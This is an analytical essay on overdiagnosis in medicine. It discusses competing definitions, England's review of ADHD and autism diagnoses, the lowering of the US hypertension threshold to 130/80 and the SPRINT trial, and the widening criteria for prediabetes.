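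For a risk factor, it makes more sense to define overdiagnosis for a group, such as everyone with a systolic pressure between 130 and 140. The group is overdiagnosed if the label and the treatment leave it worse off on balance, even though some members benefit. The drawback is that this definition requires an agreed way to weigh benefits against harms, whereas the lifetime definition only requires researchers to estimate who would have developed symptoms.

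### Is a rising count evidence?

Carter and her colleagues had already proposed a group definition of this sort, in which overdiagnosis occurs in a population when doctors there make a diagnosis that the relevant profession would accept as correct, but the label or the treatment that follows does more harm than good. In their view, citizens and patients should help decide which benefits and harms count.

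Carter criticised Wieteke van Dijk and colleagues, who had argued in 2016 that social values drive both medicalization and overdiagnosis. One of their three cases was intellectual disability in the Netherlands, where they saw no overdiagnosis because the rate of diagnosis had not risen in a decade. Carter replied that a steady rate doesn't rule out overdiagnosis. The criteria might all along have been so strict that people missed out on help, or so loose that many would have been better off without the label. The rate would be steady in either case, so only data on outcomes could distinguish these possibilities.

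Carter found a different mistake in the group's discussion of childbirth. Van Dijk's group cited WHO's view that caesarean rates above 15% bring no further fall in deaths of mothers and babies, and took higher rates as a sign of overdiagnosis. Carter approved of reasoning from outcomes but pointed out that a caesarean is an operation, so the excess would be overtreatment rather than overdiagnosis. In the third case, Alzheimer's disease, the group could not say whether drugs or admission to an institution was the more medicalizing response. Carter attributed this to a loose definition of medicalization.

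Hofmann objected to the idea that medicalization "follows from overdiagnosis in the doctor's office". A doctor cannot see overdiagnosis in the office, because she sees only a patient and a correct result. Overdiagnosis also does not medicalize a condition that was already a medical matter, such as bowel polyps.

He also denied that value-laden thresholds make overdiagnosis a social construction. In his view, a threshold sets the balance between false positives and false negatives, while overdiagnosis concerns true positives. This is right for a scan, where a tumour is either there or not, but it works less well for blood pressure, where the threshold itself defines the disease. A reading of 135 cannot be a false positive until a panel has decided what counts as high. If the panel chooses 130 rather than 140, everyone between the two becomes a true positive, so in overdefinition the panel's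 values do help to create the overdiagnosis.

Carter and Hofmann were both answering van Dijk, but their definitions also differ from each other. Hofmann's covers abnormalities that will never cause symptoms or death, while Carter's also covers conditions that do cause symptoms, if the diagnostic label makes matters worse. The difference matters most in psychiatry, where nearly everyone diagnosed already has some difficulty.

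### The British dispute

In March 2025 Wes Streeting, then the British health secretary, complained of "overdiagnosis" in mental health and thought that the system was "writing off" too many people. *Wes Streeting launches review into ADHD, autism and mental health services*, in The Independent, reports that he was answering a question about welfare and that 1.3 million people were claiming disability benefits mainly for mental or behavioural conditions. His claim only makes sense on a definition like Carter's, because he was complaining about what the label does to people. A rise in the number of claimants cannot establish that effect.

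Others thought underdiagnosis and delay were the larger problem. NHS England's *Report of the independent ADHD Taskforce* described the "historical neglect" of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) despite effective treatments. Anna Bird, who runs the charity Contact, said in its *Government launches review of mental health, autism, and ADHD* that she feared talk of overdiagnosis would cast doubt on children's "very real needs". Amanda Roestorf of the charity Autistica told the New Statesman in *Proof of need* (2026) that the real issue was how long people waited.

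In England, the number of children and young people waiting for an ADHD assessment rose from about 21,000 in April 2019 to about 270,000 by December 2025. The size of the queue indicates how many people want a diagnosis, but not how many of them would meet the criteria or benefit from the label.

In December 2025 Streeting launched an independent review under the psychologist Peter Fonagy. Its interim report, *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026), published in late March, defined overdiagnosis as giving a formal label to someone whose difficulties may not require one, or whom the label may not clearly help. It added that overdiagnosis doesn't mean the difficulties aren't real, and that underdiagnosis, misdiagnosis and overdiagnosis can all happen at once.

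The interim report also separated the number of people who have a condition from the number with a recorded diagnosis. Household surveys, which don't depend on anyone having seen a doctor, show that anxiety and depression among adults in England rose from 15 or 16% in the early 1990s to about 23% by the mid-2020s. Streeting had been talking about conditions of this sort, so the surveys are evidence against overdiagnosis as the whole explanation, though people may also have become more willing to report distress. For ADHD and autism, survey estimates were fairly stable while diagnoses rose sharply.

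The final report followed on 9 October 2026. Qazinform's *England urged to rethink mental health, ADHD and autism support* (2026) gives the report's figures for recorded diagnoses, and Storey, in *Generation of children risk being damaged by over-diagnosis of autism and ADHD*, gives estimates of how many children actually have each condition. The two sets of figures cover slightly different age groups.

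| Condition | Recorded in 2000 | Recorded in 2025 | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 0.26% (ages 12–17) | 3.88% (ages 12–17) | 3.8% (ages 5–15) |
| Autism | 0.24% (ages 6–11) | 4.58% (ages 6–11) | 1.2% (ages 5–19) |

Recorded ADHD rose about fifteenfold, as did thyroid cancer in South Korea, but the starting point for ADHD was clearly too low. If the estimate is right, doctors in 2000 had identified only about one in fifteen of the teenagers with ADHD, and by 2025 the recorded rate roughly matched the estimate. Autism is the stronger candidate for overdiagnosis, because its recorded rate is now nearly four times the estimate. But some of the population data are almost a decade old, according to *England review calls for tougher rules on private assessments* (2026), and the diagnostic criteria have changed. Some of the excess could also be misdiagnosis.

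Fonagy and his colleagues wrote that they "cannot conclude that overdiagnosis is occurring at scale" but warned of an "increased risk of misdiagnosis and overdiagnosis", as quoted in Hits Radio's *ADHD and autism review finds risk of overdiagnosis*. Both sides have overstated these findings. NSUN's *Putting 'overdiagnosis' to bed* (2026), from a network of people who have used mental health services, reports that the review found that there is no large-scale overdiagnosis, which is a stronger claim than being unable to conclude that there is. Storey's headline describes a generation of children as at risk of damage.

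Qazinform reports that people now coming forward are no less impaired than those doctors identified in the past. If clinicians had been stretching the criteria, the newcomers should have milder difficulties. This is the most useful finding on the question, but it should be treated with caution, because the interim report had said in March that England lacked reliable national data on the severity of cases.

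The evidence that labels do harm is weaker. Children who receive a diagnosis of autism or ADHD before 17 are about four times as likely as others to be out of education, work and training between 16 and 24. The label may discourage them, but the difficulties that led to the diagnosis could produce the same result. A fair test would compare equally impaired children with and without a diagnosis.

England may also change how much people benefit from a diagnosis. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) calls diagnosis "the primary gateway to support" and recommends helping people according to need before, during and after assessment. The government has promised to move in that direction. At present, a child with mild difficulties may benefit a good deal from a diagnosis because the school offers little without one.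 If the school provided a quiet room to any child who needed it, a diagnosis would benefit the child less but carry the same risks. By Carter's definition, some diagnoses that are justified today would then become overdiagnoses, even though neither the children nor the criteria had changed.

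## Lowering a threshold: high blood pressure

In November 2017, a guideline panel lowered the US threshold for hypertension, or high blood pressure, from 140/90 to 130/80. Reaching either number is enough for the diagnosis, so an American with a blood pressure of 134/78 went from having "prehypertension" to having stage 1 hypertension. Bulliard and Chiolero gave changes of this kind as their example of overdefinition. Whether this one left the new patients worse off depends on how high their risk already was and on what doctors did after diagnosing them.

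### Two reports that kept 140/90

In 2003 a panel of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute published the seventh report of the Joint National Committee, known as JNC 7. The panel, some of whose members had ties to drug companies, left the threshold for hypertension at 140/90. It also created a pre-disease below that threshold, called prehypertension, for anyone with a systolic pressure of 120 to 139 or a diastolic pressure of 80 to 89. The previous report, from 1997, had called the lower part of that range "normal" and the upper part "high-normal".

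The panel introduced prehypertension because risk starts rising well below 140. From about 115/75 upward, the risk of dying from heart disease or stroke roughly doubles with each increase of 20 mmHg systolic or 10 mmHg diastolic. The panel said prehypertension was not a disease. It wanted the name to prompt people to lose weight, exercise and eat less salt, and it reserved drugs for those who also had diabetes or kidney disease.

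In 2013 the institute stopped writing guidelines, and the panel it had appointed for an eighth report published its conclusions independently in 2014. The panel relied almost entirely on randomised trials, and found good evidence for treating people aged 60 and over to a systolic pressure below 150. Two Japanese trials had found no clear benefit from aiming below 140. The panel therefore advised doctors to start drugs in this age group at 150/90 rather than 140/90, and to aim for a pressure below that. Five of the 17 members publicly dissented because they thought the evidence was too weak to justify relaxing a target that had served high-risk patients well.

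The 2014 panel did not change the definition of hypertension, but it no longer advised drugs for some people who met it, such as a 65-year-old with a reading of 145/80 and no diabetes or kidney disease.

### The SPRINT trial

Evidence from the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial, or SPRINT, moved American panels the other way. Between 2010 and 2013 its investigators enrolled 9,361 people aged 50 or over with a systolic pressure of 130 to 180. Everyone also had to be at high risk, which meant having cardiovascular disease or chronic kidney disease, being at least 75, or having a ten-year risk of at least 15% on the Framingham score, a calculator based on a long-running study of a Massachusetts town. The investigators excluded nursing home residents and people with diabetes or a past stroke. The average participant was 68, and about nine in ten already took blood pressure drugs.

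Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 in half of the participants and below 140 in the other half. They reduced the drugs of people in the below-140 group whose pressure fell too far under the target, so the trial compared more treatment with less, not with none. After a year, systolic pressure averaged 121 in the below-120 group, who took about three drugs each, and 136 in the below-140 group, who took about two.

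Staff measured blood pressure with an automatic device after the participant had sat quietly for five minutes, and they averaged three readings. At many sites, staff left the room while the device ran.

The main outcome combined heart attacks and other acute coronary problems, strokes, heart failure and cardiovascular deaths.

| SPRINT result | Target below 120 | Target below 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome, per year | 1.65% | 2.19% |
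| Death from any cause, per year | 1.03% | 1.40% |
| Any serious adverse event, whole trial | 38.3% | 37.1% |
| Serious adverse events that investigators linked to treatment, whole trial | 4.7% | 2.5% |

*PREVENT, Detect, Treat* (2025), from NephJC, an online journal club for kidney specialists, reports these results as relative reductions of 25% in the main outcome and 27% in deaths. In absolute terms, treating 1,000 such people to the lower target for a little over three years prevented about 16 main-outcome events and 12 deaths. It also caused about 22 more serious adverse events that investigators linked to treatment, mainly dangerously low pressure, fainting, and sudden kidney injury. Serious falls were equally common in both groups. The trade-off looks good because most patients would probably accept a higher chance of fainting for a lower chance of dying.

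The institute stopped the trial in August 2015, after a median of 3.3 years instead of the planned five, because the below-120 group was doing much better. Trials stopped early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, since investigators are most likely to stop when chance has widened the gap between groups. A later analysis that included events from the trial's last months found almost the same reduction.

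SPRINT is strong evidence for a lower target in older, high-risk people, most of whom already had a diagnosis. Its investigators excluded people at low risk, so they did not study what happens when a doctor tells a healthy 45-year-old with a reading of 134 that she has hypertension.

### What changed in 2017

The new definition came from a panel of the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA), chaired by Paul Whelton, who had also chaired SPRINT's steering committee. The panel abolished prehypertension. It moved people with a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 or a diastolic pressure of 80 to 89 into stage 1 hypertension, and called a systolic pressure of 120 to 129 "elevated" if the diastolic was below 80. The change was "largely based on SPRINT data", according to *New ACC/AHA Hypertension Guidelines Still Urge Early Treatment but With Some Twists* (2025),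 from the cardiology news service TCTMD.

Lauder, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) report in *Debate on the 2025 Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation, and Management* that the lower threshold raised the share of American adults with hypertension from 32% to 46%. They add that applying it worldwide would raise the number of people with hypertension by 72%.

Recommended drug treatment expanded much less than the diagnosis did. Paul Muntner and colleagues, using national survey data when the guideline came out, estimated that the share of adults labelled as having high blood pressure rose from 31.9% to 45.6%, while the share advised to take drugs rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%. Of the newly labelled, who made up about 13.7% of adults, most (9.4% of adults) were advised to change their habits but not to take drugs. The other three in ten or so (4.3% of adults) were advised to take drugs,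 and over half of them already qualified under JNC 7 because of diabetes or kidney disease.

Lauder and colleagues write that about 1 in 10 people classed as hypertensive are given lifestyle advice alone. By Muntner's figures, this group is about 1 in 10 of all adults, or 1 in 5 of those classed as hypertensive.

### Arguments for 130/80

Supporters of the lower threshold point out that risk does not jump at 140. Among people without other major risk factors, cardiovascular events become more common as systolic pressure rises from levels as low as 90, according to the current American (ACC/AHA) guideline (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025). Many of the deaths that researchers attribute to high blood pressure occur in people below 140. Drugs seem to work below 140 too. Lauder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 613,815 participants in which each 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure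 cut major cardiovascular events by 20% and deaths by 13%.

Jones and colleagues also argue that delaying treatment may allow permanent damage. People whose treatment has brought their blood pressure below 120/80 still have twice the cardiovascular risk of people who are below 120/80 without it. Stiff or scarred arteries could explain this, but so could the weight, diet or genes that raised their blood pressure, since blood pressure drugs don't change these.

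None of this shows that the threshold should be 130. Lauder and colleagues observe that a panel recommending treatment wherever trials have found a relative benefit would have to recommend it for the vast majority of adults. Jones and colleagues call their choice of categories "pragmatic", which seems fair.

The other main argument is that an earlier diagnosis gives people an earlier reason to change their habits. Cutting salt lowers systolic pressure by about 6 to 8 mmHg in people with hypertension and 1 to 4 in people without it, and a diet rich in fruit, vegetables and low-fat dairy has a similar effect. But doctors could already give this advice to people with prehypertension. *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline-at-a-Glance*, by Gulati, Moore and Cibotti-Sun, shows that the 2017 advice on diet, salt and exercise was for adults with elevated pressure or hypertension, while the 2025 advice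 is for adults "with or without hypertension". If everyone should eat less salt, nobody needs a diagnosis to receive the advice. A diagnosis might still make people more likely to follow it, but blood pressure trials don't settle that.

### Why the family doctors refused

In December 2017 the American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the new guideline and continued to endorse the 2014 report. This mattered because family doctors diagnose and treat most hypertension.

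The academy objected mainly to the method. The panel had commissioned a systematic review of only four questions, though the guideline made many more recommendations. It had given SPRINT great weight and other trials little, and had not systematically reviewed the harms of treating people to lower pressures. The academy also objected to intellectual conflicts of interest, most obviously that the chair of SPRINT's steering committee had led the panel that judged the trial's importance. A recommendation made under such a conflict may still be right, but it is harder to know whether a less involved panel would have made it.

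Part of this criticism has weakened with time, because the case for lower targets in high-risk people no longer rests on one study. Lauder and colleagues count five large trials of intensive treatment, including SPRINT, and in four of them the lower target reduced the main outcome. The exception was ACCORD-BP, a trial in people with diabetes, but BPROAD, a later diabetes trial, did find a benefit. All five trials enrolled people at high risk, so they provide no evidence about the low-risk adults who made up most of those newly labelled with high blood pressure.

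*New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment to Reduce CVD* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) lists eleven societies that endorsed the 2025 guideline, and the academy is not among them.

Measurement is also a problem, because an ordinary clinic reading, often from a patient who has just walked in and is still talking, tends to be higher than one taken by SPRINT's method. If it runs 8 mmHg high, someone whose pressure would have been 124 in the trial reads 132 and appears to have hypertension. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that measurement errors are common, and they recommend a standard protocol and readings outside the clinic to confirm a diagnosis. They also report that in the few randomised comparisons, automatic readings hardly differed between staff being present and absent, provided that staff followed the protocol. Quiet rest and careful technique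 therefore probably matter more than whether staff are present. A clinic that skips these steps is applying the 130 threshold to readings taken differently from those that justified it.

A diagnosis of high blood pressure has drawbacks even when it doesn't lead to medication. Lauder and colleagues mention its effects on how people see their own health and on what they pay for insurance. They favour low treatment targets, but they think a diagnostic threshold of 140/90 may be "the most practical and balanced approach", as long as treatment doesn't depend on that number alone.

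### A calculator between the label and the drug

Since 2017 American panels have used estimated risk to decide which people with stage 1 hypertension should take drugs immediately. The 2017 panel set the cutoff at a ten-year risk of 10%. For people below it who had no cardiovascular disease, diabetes or kidney disease, the panel recommended lifestyle changes, and drugs only if their blood pressure reached 140/90. It therefore classed some people as having hypertension without recommending that they take drugs immediately.

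The 2025 panel kept the 130/80 definition but replaced the old risk calculator with PREVENT, which estimates the chance of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and other data. The old equations had overestimated risk about twofold in a sample of 3.3 million adults. PREVENT gives lower estimates, and the panel lowered the risk threshold to 7.5%. A commentary from the European Renal Association equates this with a Framingham score of 15%, one of the entry criteria for SPRINT. The new threshold is therefore close to the edge of the population that SPRINT studied.

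The two changes roughly cancelled out. Sayed, Peterson and Navar (2026), in *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines on the initiation*, applied the 2017 and 2025 rules to national survey data on adults not taking blood pressure drugs. The 2017 rules made 33.6 million of them eligible for drugs, and the 2025 rules made 33.2 million eligible immediately.

The 2025 panel's large change was to recommend drugs for people below the risk threshold too, if their blood pressure is still at or above 130/80 after three to six months of trying to change their habits. This makes up to 19.0 million more people eligible than under the 2017 rules.

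The panel gave this recommendation its strongest grade, class 1. *Advancing Risk-Based Approaches in Blood Pressure Management*, a critical commentary by Rahimi, Nazarzadeh and Rodgers (2025), describes it as the much weaker class 2b, but that grade belongs to the advice on how far to lower blood pressure in low-risk people, not to the advice on starting drugs. The panel recommends drugs for high-risk people to reduce cardiovascular events and deaths, and for low-risk people "to prevent target organ damage and mitigate further increases in BP".

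The more modest purpose fits the evidence. Rahimi and colleagues point out that even the lowest-risk group in the meta-analyses behind the recommendation had a ten-year risk of about 10%. One trial, PREVER-Prevention, did treat apparently low-risk people with pressures of 120 to 139 over 80 to 89, and treatment reduced the number who went on to reach 140/90. The trial was too small to show an effect on heart attacks or strokes, and its result is a little circular, because a drug that lowers blood pressure will delay its rise to a set threshold.

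### How much low-risk people stand to gain

Without direct trials, the benefit has to come from extrapolation. Rahimi and colleagues assume that each 5 mmHg fall in systolic pressure multiplies risk by 0.90, whatever the starting risk. If r is the ten-year risk and d is the fall in mmHg, then

number needed to treat = 1 / [r × (1 − 0.90^(d/5))].

For a risk of 5%, a fall from 135 to 120 gives about 70, and a fall from 135 to 130 gives 200. The people newly eligible under the 2025 rules were at even lower risk. In Sayed's data, they were 45 years old on average and had a ten-year risk of 2.4%. The same formula gives the following numbers.

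| Ten-year risk | Treated for ten years to prevent one event, 5 mmHg fall | Same, 15 mmHg fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (lowest-risk group in the trials) | 100 | 37 |
| 5% | 200 | 74 |
| 2.4% (average of the newly eligible) | 417 | 154 |

The 5 mmHg column is probably more accurate for the newly eligible. Their average pressure was 127/82, so many must have qualified on the diastolic number alone, and a fall of 15 would lower their average systolic pressure to 112. The formula leaves out any separate benefit from lower diastolic pressure, so 417 may be somewhat too pessimistic.

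Under the break-even rule, treatment that removes a tenth of a 2.4% risk helps on balance only if fewer than about 1 person in 400 suffers a harm as bad as a heart attack over ten years. That standard is demanding but not impossible to meet. Rahimi and colleagues note that one class of drug, the angiotensin receptor blockers, is cheap and caused fewer adverse effects than placebo when patients took it alone. SPRINT's rates of fainting and kidney injury are a poor guide to a 45-year-old on one drug, because they came from people in their late sixties on about three.

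The best argument for treating these people is that ten years is too short a period for judging their risk. Their 30-year risk was 14.4%. If a 5 mmHg reduction removed a tenth of that risk, doctors would have to treat about 69 people for 30 years to prevent one event. This assumes that an effect measured over a few years lasts for decades, and that people keep taking the pills. It also compares treatment now with no treatment for 30 years, but the realistic alternative is to start treatment when a person's risk or blood pressure rises. No trial has compared treating now with waiting. Lauder and colleagues support the 2025 panel's low targets for high-risk patients, but conclude that treating everyone in stage 1 could lead to overtreatment, with adverse events possibly outweighing the benefit.

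For most people in stage 1, the calculator now affects when they start drugs more than whether they do. Rahimi and colleagues estimate that about 23 million American adults fall into the group for whom the panel asks doctors to calculate risk, but only about 2.5 million of them exceed 7.5%. Perhaps a fifth of the other 21 million or so will get under 130/80 by changing their habits, and the panel advises the remaining 17 million or so to take drugs anyway.

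### The European alternative

The European Society of Hypertension (ESH) in 2023 and the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) in 2024 had largely the same trials to work from, and both kept the threshold at 140/90.

| | ESH 2023 | ESC 2024 | ACC/AHA 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for hypertension | 140/90 | 140/90 | 130/80 |
| Systolic 120–129 | Normal | Elevated | Elevated |
| Systolic 130–139 | High-normal | Elevated | Stage 1 hypertension |
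| Drugs at 130–139 | For people with a history of cardiovascular disease | For high-risk people, after 3 months of lifestyle change | For high-risk people at once; for others after 3 to 6 months of lifestyle change |
| Usual systolic target | 120–129 up to age 64, higher at older ages | 120–129 | Below 130, with encouragement to go below 120 |

The ESC counts people as high-risk if they have a condition such as cardiovascular disease or kidney disease, if its calculator puts their ten-year risk at 10% or more, or if that risk is 5 to 10% and other factors suggest a higher risk. The ESC calculator and PREVENT predict different sets of events, so the same percentage does not represent the same risk on both.

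Two people have a blood pressure of 134/78 that diet and exercise have failed to lower. One is a healthy 45-year-old woman at low risk, and the other is a 66-year-old man who has never had heart trouble but whose risk is high on either calculator. American doctors who follow their guideline would diagnose both with hypertension and prescribe them drugs. Doctors who follow the ESC guideline would diagnose neither with hypertension and prescribe drugs only to the man. Those who follow the ESH guideline would call both readings high-normal and prescribe no drugs.

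As the ESC has done, a panel can lower the pressure at which high-risk people start drugs without lowering the threshold for the disease. Rahimi and colleagues report that the ESC's rules would recommend drugs for about 1 to 4% of European adults on the basis of high predicted risk and moderately raised pressure. The man in the example loses nothing by lacking the label, and the woman avoids both the label and the drugs. If treating low-risk people turns out to prevent many heart attacks over 30 years, though, she will have missed that benefit.

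The ESC kept its threshold for hypertension at 140/90 but extended the "elevated" category below it. That category begins at a systolic pressure of 120 or a diastolic pressure of 70, so a reading of 118/72, which is normal by the American definition, is elevated by the European one.

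## Naming a pre-disease: prediabetes

American panels dropped the term prehypertension in 2017, but prediabetes, the corresponding category for blood sugar, is still in use and has grown. It covers people whose blood sugar is higher than the American Diabetes Association considers normal but below the threshold for diabetes. About one in three American adults qualifies, and the condition causes no symptoms. The best evidence for treating it comes from a trial that ended in 2001, before the association adopted most of its current criteria.

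### Three tests

Doctors can diagnose prediabetes with any of three blood tests. The fasting glucose test measures blood sugar after at least eight hours without food, and the oral glucose tolerance test measures it two hours after a sugary drink. The third test measures HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells) that has glucose attached to it. Because red cells live for about 120 days, HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months.

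HbA1c is the most convenient test because it needs no fasting and varies little from day to day. But anaemia, kidney failure and some inherited forms of haemoglobin distort its results, according to the American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025). Fasting glucose is cheap to measure but varies considerably within the same person. The glucose tolerance test is rarely used outside pregnancy and requires patients to eat enough carbohydrate for the three days beforehand.

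### How the range grew

| Year | Change | WHO's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Impaired glucose tolerance: 140–199 mg/dL two hours after the drink | Uses the same range |
| 1997 | Impaired fasting glucose: 110–125 mg/dL | Adopted the same range |
| 2003 | The association lowers the bottom of the fasting range to 100 | Kept 110 |
| 2009 | An international expert committee suggests closer monitoring from an HbA1c of 6.0%, without a named category | Set no range below the diabetes threshold of 6.5% |
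| 2010 | The association adds an HbA1c range of 5.7–6.4% | Set no range below 6.5% |

The association created impaired fasting glucose in the same revision that lowered the fasting threshold for diabetes to 126. In 2003 it moved the category's lower limit to 100 because far fewer people with impaired fasting glucose than with impaired glucose tolerance went on to develop diabetes. Davidson and Kahn explain in *A Reappraisal of Prediabetes* that the change brought the two numbers closer together. It did so by adding people at lower risk, so the average person with impaired fasting glucose became less likely to develop diabetes.

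HbA1c followed a similar course. The 2009 committee, convened by the association, its European counterpart and the International Diabetes Federation, recommended diagnosing diabetes at 6.5% because of the link with retinopathy. It opposed creating any category below that because risk rises continuously. The association accepted 6.5% for diabetes but created a lower category anyway. According to Davidson and Kahn, it apparently chose 5.7% as the lower limit by applying models of future risk to one-time measurements from a national survey, rather than by following people over time.

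WHO and the International Diabetes Federation have called the range between normal and diabetic "intermediate hyperglycemia" since 2006. WHO still starts the fasting glucose range at 110 mg/dL and has not endorsed HbA1c for identifying the condition, according to *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, a 2026 review. Several other bodies use HbA1c and start the range at 6.0%.

The epidemiologist Rani Marx (2024) experienced the effects of such changes as a patient when her doctor told her that she had prediabetes. She was 62, of normal weight, and exercised every day. Her HbA1c was 6.1% and then 5.9%. Her old records showed 6.0% in 2007 and 5.9% in 2008, which had not concerned her doctor at the time because the normal range then ran up to 6.1%. Her HbA1c had hardly changed in 15 years, but she now lay awake wondering whether she would lose her sight or a limb.

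### Choosing the word

The association began using "prediabetes" in 2001 in place of two technical names, impaired glucose tolerance and impaired fasting glucose. Richard Kahn, then its chief scientific and medical officer, told the magazine Endocrine News that the association's head of press relations had asked for a term that would convey the threat of diabetes to the public, and that he and other experts settled on the word. Charles Piller, an investigative correspondent for the journal *Science*, wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Prediabetes is an alarming diagnosis. But is it a disease?* (2019) that the alarm was intentional, in the hope that patients with slightly raised blood sugar would take every possible step to avoid diabetes.

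Kahn now calls the effort a "big mistake" and says the use of the term grew in ways nobody could have foreseen. In 2016 he and the diabetes specialist Mayer Davidson proposed confining prediabetes to a fasting glucose of at least 110 mg/dL or an HbA1c of at least 6.0%, which would undo the 2003 and 2010 changes.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 12 million Americans fitted the category when the word was new, and 84 million by 2019. Piller attributes the increase to the lower thresholds, which must explain much of it, though an older and heavier population probably contributed.

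The association has warned in its standards that prediabetes "should not be viewed as a clinical entity in its own right". Its public message has been less careful. Marx describes a billboard that showed a shark beneath a swimmer and compared the risk of a shark attack, 1 in 11.5 million, with the risk of prediabetes, 1 in 3 adults. Endocrine News cites an estimate that an online quiz sponsored by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the American Medical Association would rate 81% of Americans aged 60 and over as at risk of prediabetes. The geriatricians Kenneth Lam and Sei Lee call prediabetes "a risk factor twice removed", because they regard diabetes itself as closer to a risk factor than to an illness.

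### How many people have it

In one population of middle-aged adults, the prevalence of prediabetes was 4.3% by the International Expert Committee's HbA1c range of 6.0–6.4% and 43.5% by the American Diabetes Association's fasting glucose range of 100–125 mg/dL. The epidemiologist Elizabeth Selvin presented these figures at a 2022 congress covered by The Hospitalist. Marx cites related estimates that 2.5% of people meet the criteria on all three tests and 51.3% meet them on any one.

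Figures from China prompted John Yudkin, a physician at University College London, and Victor Montori, a diabetes specialist at the Mayo Clinic, to write their critique of the diagnosis. By the association's criteria, 50.1% of Chinese adults, or 493 million people, had prediabetes, while 8.3% had impaired glucose tolerance. "It just seemed crazy," Yudkin says in Healio's *Prediabetes criteria could be costly for patients, health care system*.

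Part of the uncertainty comes from measurement. *Associations of Different Definitions of Prediabetes and Diabetes* reports that another national survey of China, from 2013, found a prevalence of 36.2% by the association's criteria, 16.4% by WHO's and 3.0% by the expert committee's. Differences in sampling or laboratory methods probably explain the gap between 36.2% and the earlier survey's 50.1%, since it is unlikely that 14% of Chinese adults recovered between the two surveys.

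The three tests also identify different people. *Toward targeted prevention*, a study of 5,312 Germans without diabetes, found that 33% had impaired fasting glucose, 16% had impaired glucose tolerance and 26% had a raised HbA1c. Half of the participants met at least one of these criteria. The three percentages add up to 75, so those who met any criterion met 1.5 on average, and at least half of them met only one.

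A Dutch study applied both definitions of prediabetes to about 9,000 people over 45 in Rotterdam. The American Diabetes Association's criteria, which use a lower fasting glucose limit, labelled 40% of them, and those labelled had a 14% risk of developing diabetes within ten years. The WHO's criteria labelled 16%, who had a 25% risk.

| | Labelled | Develop diabetes within ten years | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
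| WHO criteria | 160 | 40 | 25% |
| Added by the association's criteria | 240 | 16 | about 7% |
| All under the association's criteria | 400 | 56 | 14% |

The wider definition identifies 16 more people who will develop diabetes in that time, but it also labels 224 who will not. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a doctor can do for the 16.

### The Diabetes Prevention Program

The Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial that ran at 27 centres from 1996 to 2001, enrolled 3,234 overweight adults with an average age of 51. Participants had to have impaired glucose tolerance and, at most centres, a fasting glucose of 5.3 to 6.9 mmol/L (about 95 to 125 mg/dL), according to *Shared and distinct metabolomics profiles associated with microvascular complications*.

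The investigators randomly assigned participants to three groups. The lifestyle group had 16 individual lessons over 24 weeks and then monthly sessions, aiming to lose at least 7% of their weight through a low-fat, low-calorie diet and 150 minutes of exercise a week. The second group took 850 mg of metformin, a cheap drug that lowers blood sugar, twice a day, and the third took a placebo. According to *Long-term impact of Diabetes Prevention Program interventions on walking endurance*, the metformin and placebo groups received only written advice and one lifestyle session a year.

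After an average of 2.8 years, the lifestyle programme had cut new cases of diabetes by 58% compared with placebo, and metformin by 31%. At three years, 28.9% of the placebo group, 21.7% of the metformin group and 14.4% of the lifestyle group had developed diabetes. Both effects are large by the standards of preventive medicine. The number needed to treat for three years to prevent one case was about 7 for the lifestyle programme and 14 for metformin.

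The investigators stopped the trial early because of this success and offered everyone a shortened version of the lifestyle programme. They withdrew the placebo and let the metformin group continue taking the drug. *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* reports that after 15 years, 62% of the original placebo group had diabetes, against 56% of the metformin group and 55% of the lifestyle group. The difference between the placebo and lifestyle groups had shrunk from 14.5 percentage points to 7, partly because the placebo group had also received lifestyle lessons by then. *Metformin-Enhanced Digital Therapeutics for the Affordable Primary Prevention of Diabetes* reports that at 21 years the incidence of diabetes was still 24% lower in the lifestyle group and 17% lower in the metformin group.

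Most of the people who avoided diabetes at first seem to have only postponed it. Postponing diabetes is worthwhile if it also postpones blindness, kidney failure and heart attacks, but the results for these are weaker. *Non-diabetes status after diagnosis of impaired glucose tolerance* reports that neither metformin nor the lifestyle programme reduced cardiovascular events over 21 years. A Finnish trial also found no cardiovascular benefit in its first ten years, though a lifestyle trial in Da Qing, China, found fewer deaths.

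The association cites lower rates of eye and kidney damage among participants who did not progress to diabetes. But this compares participants by outcome rather than by assigned group, and those who did not progress may have had milder metabolic problems from the start.

When the trial ended, 668 people who had not developed diabetes on metformin stopped taking it, and within two weeks 48 of them (7.2%) met the criteria for diabetes. Davidson and Kahn conclude that such drugs lower current glucose without changing its underlying rise. This conclusion may be too strong, because most people still did not meet the criteria after two weeks off metformin, and the drug's advantage was still visible years later. Davidson and Kahn also ask whether prescribing metformin before diabetes simply lowers the threshold for the disease without public discussion, since doctors usually prescribe it at diagnosis.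 That question doesn't depend on their conclusion about how the drug works.

### Does the result carry over?

Everyone in the Diabetes Prevention Program had impaired glucose tolerance, but a doctor can now diagnose prediabetes without a glucose tolerance test. In the German study, only about a third of the people who met the association's criteria had impaired glucose tolerance, so the other two thirds could not have entered the trial.

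The association acknowledges in its standards that prevention has worked mainly in people with impaired glucose tolerance, and not in those who qualify as prediabetic only by fasting glucose or HbA1c. In *The epidemic of pre-diabetes*, Yudkin and Montori (2014) had more bluntly called it a "leap of faith" to expect that treating the newly defined groups would reduce illness and death.

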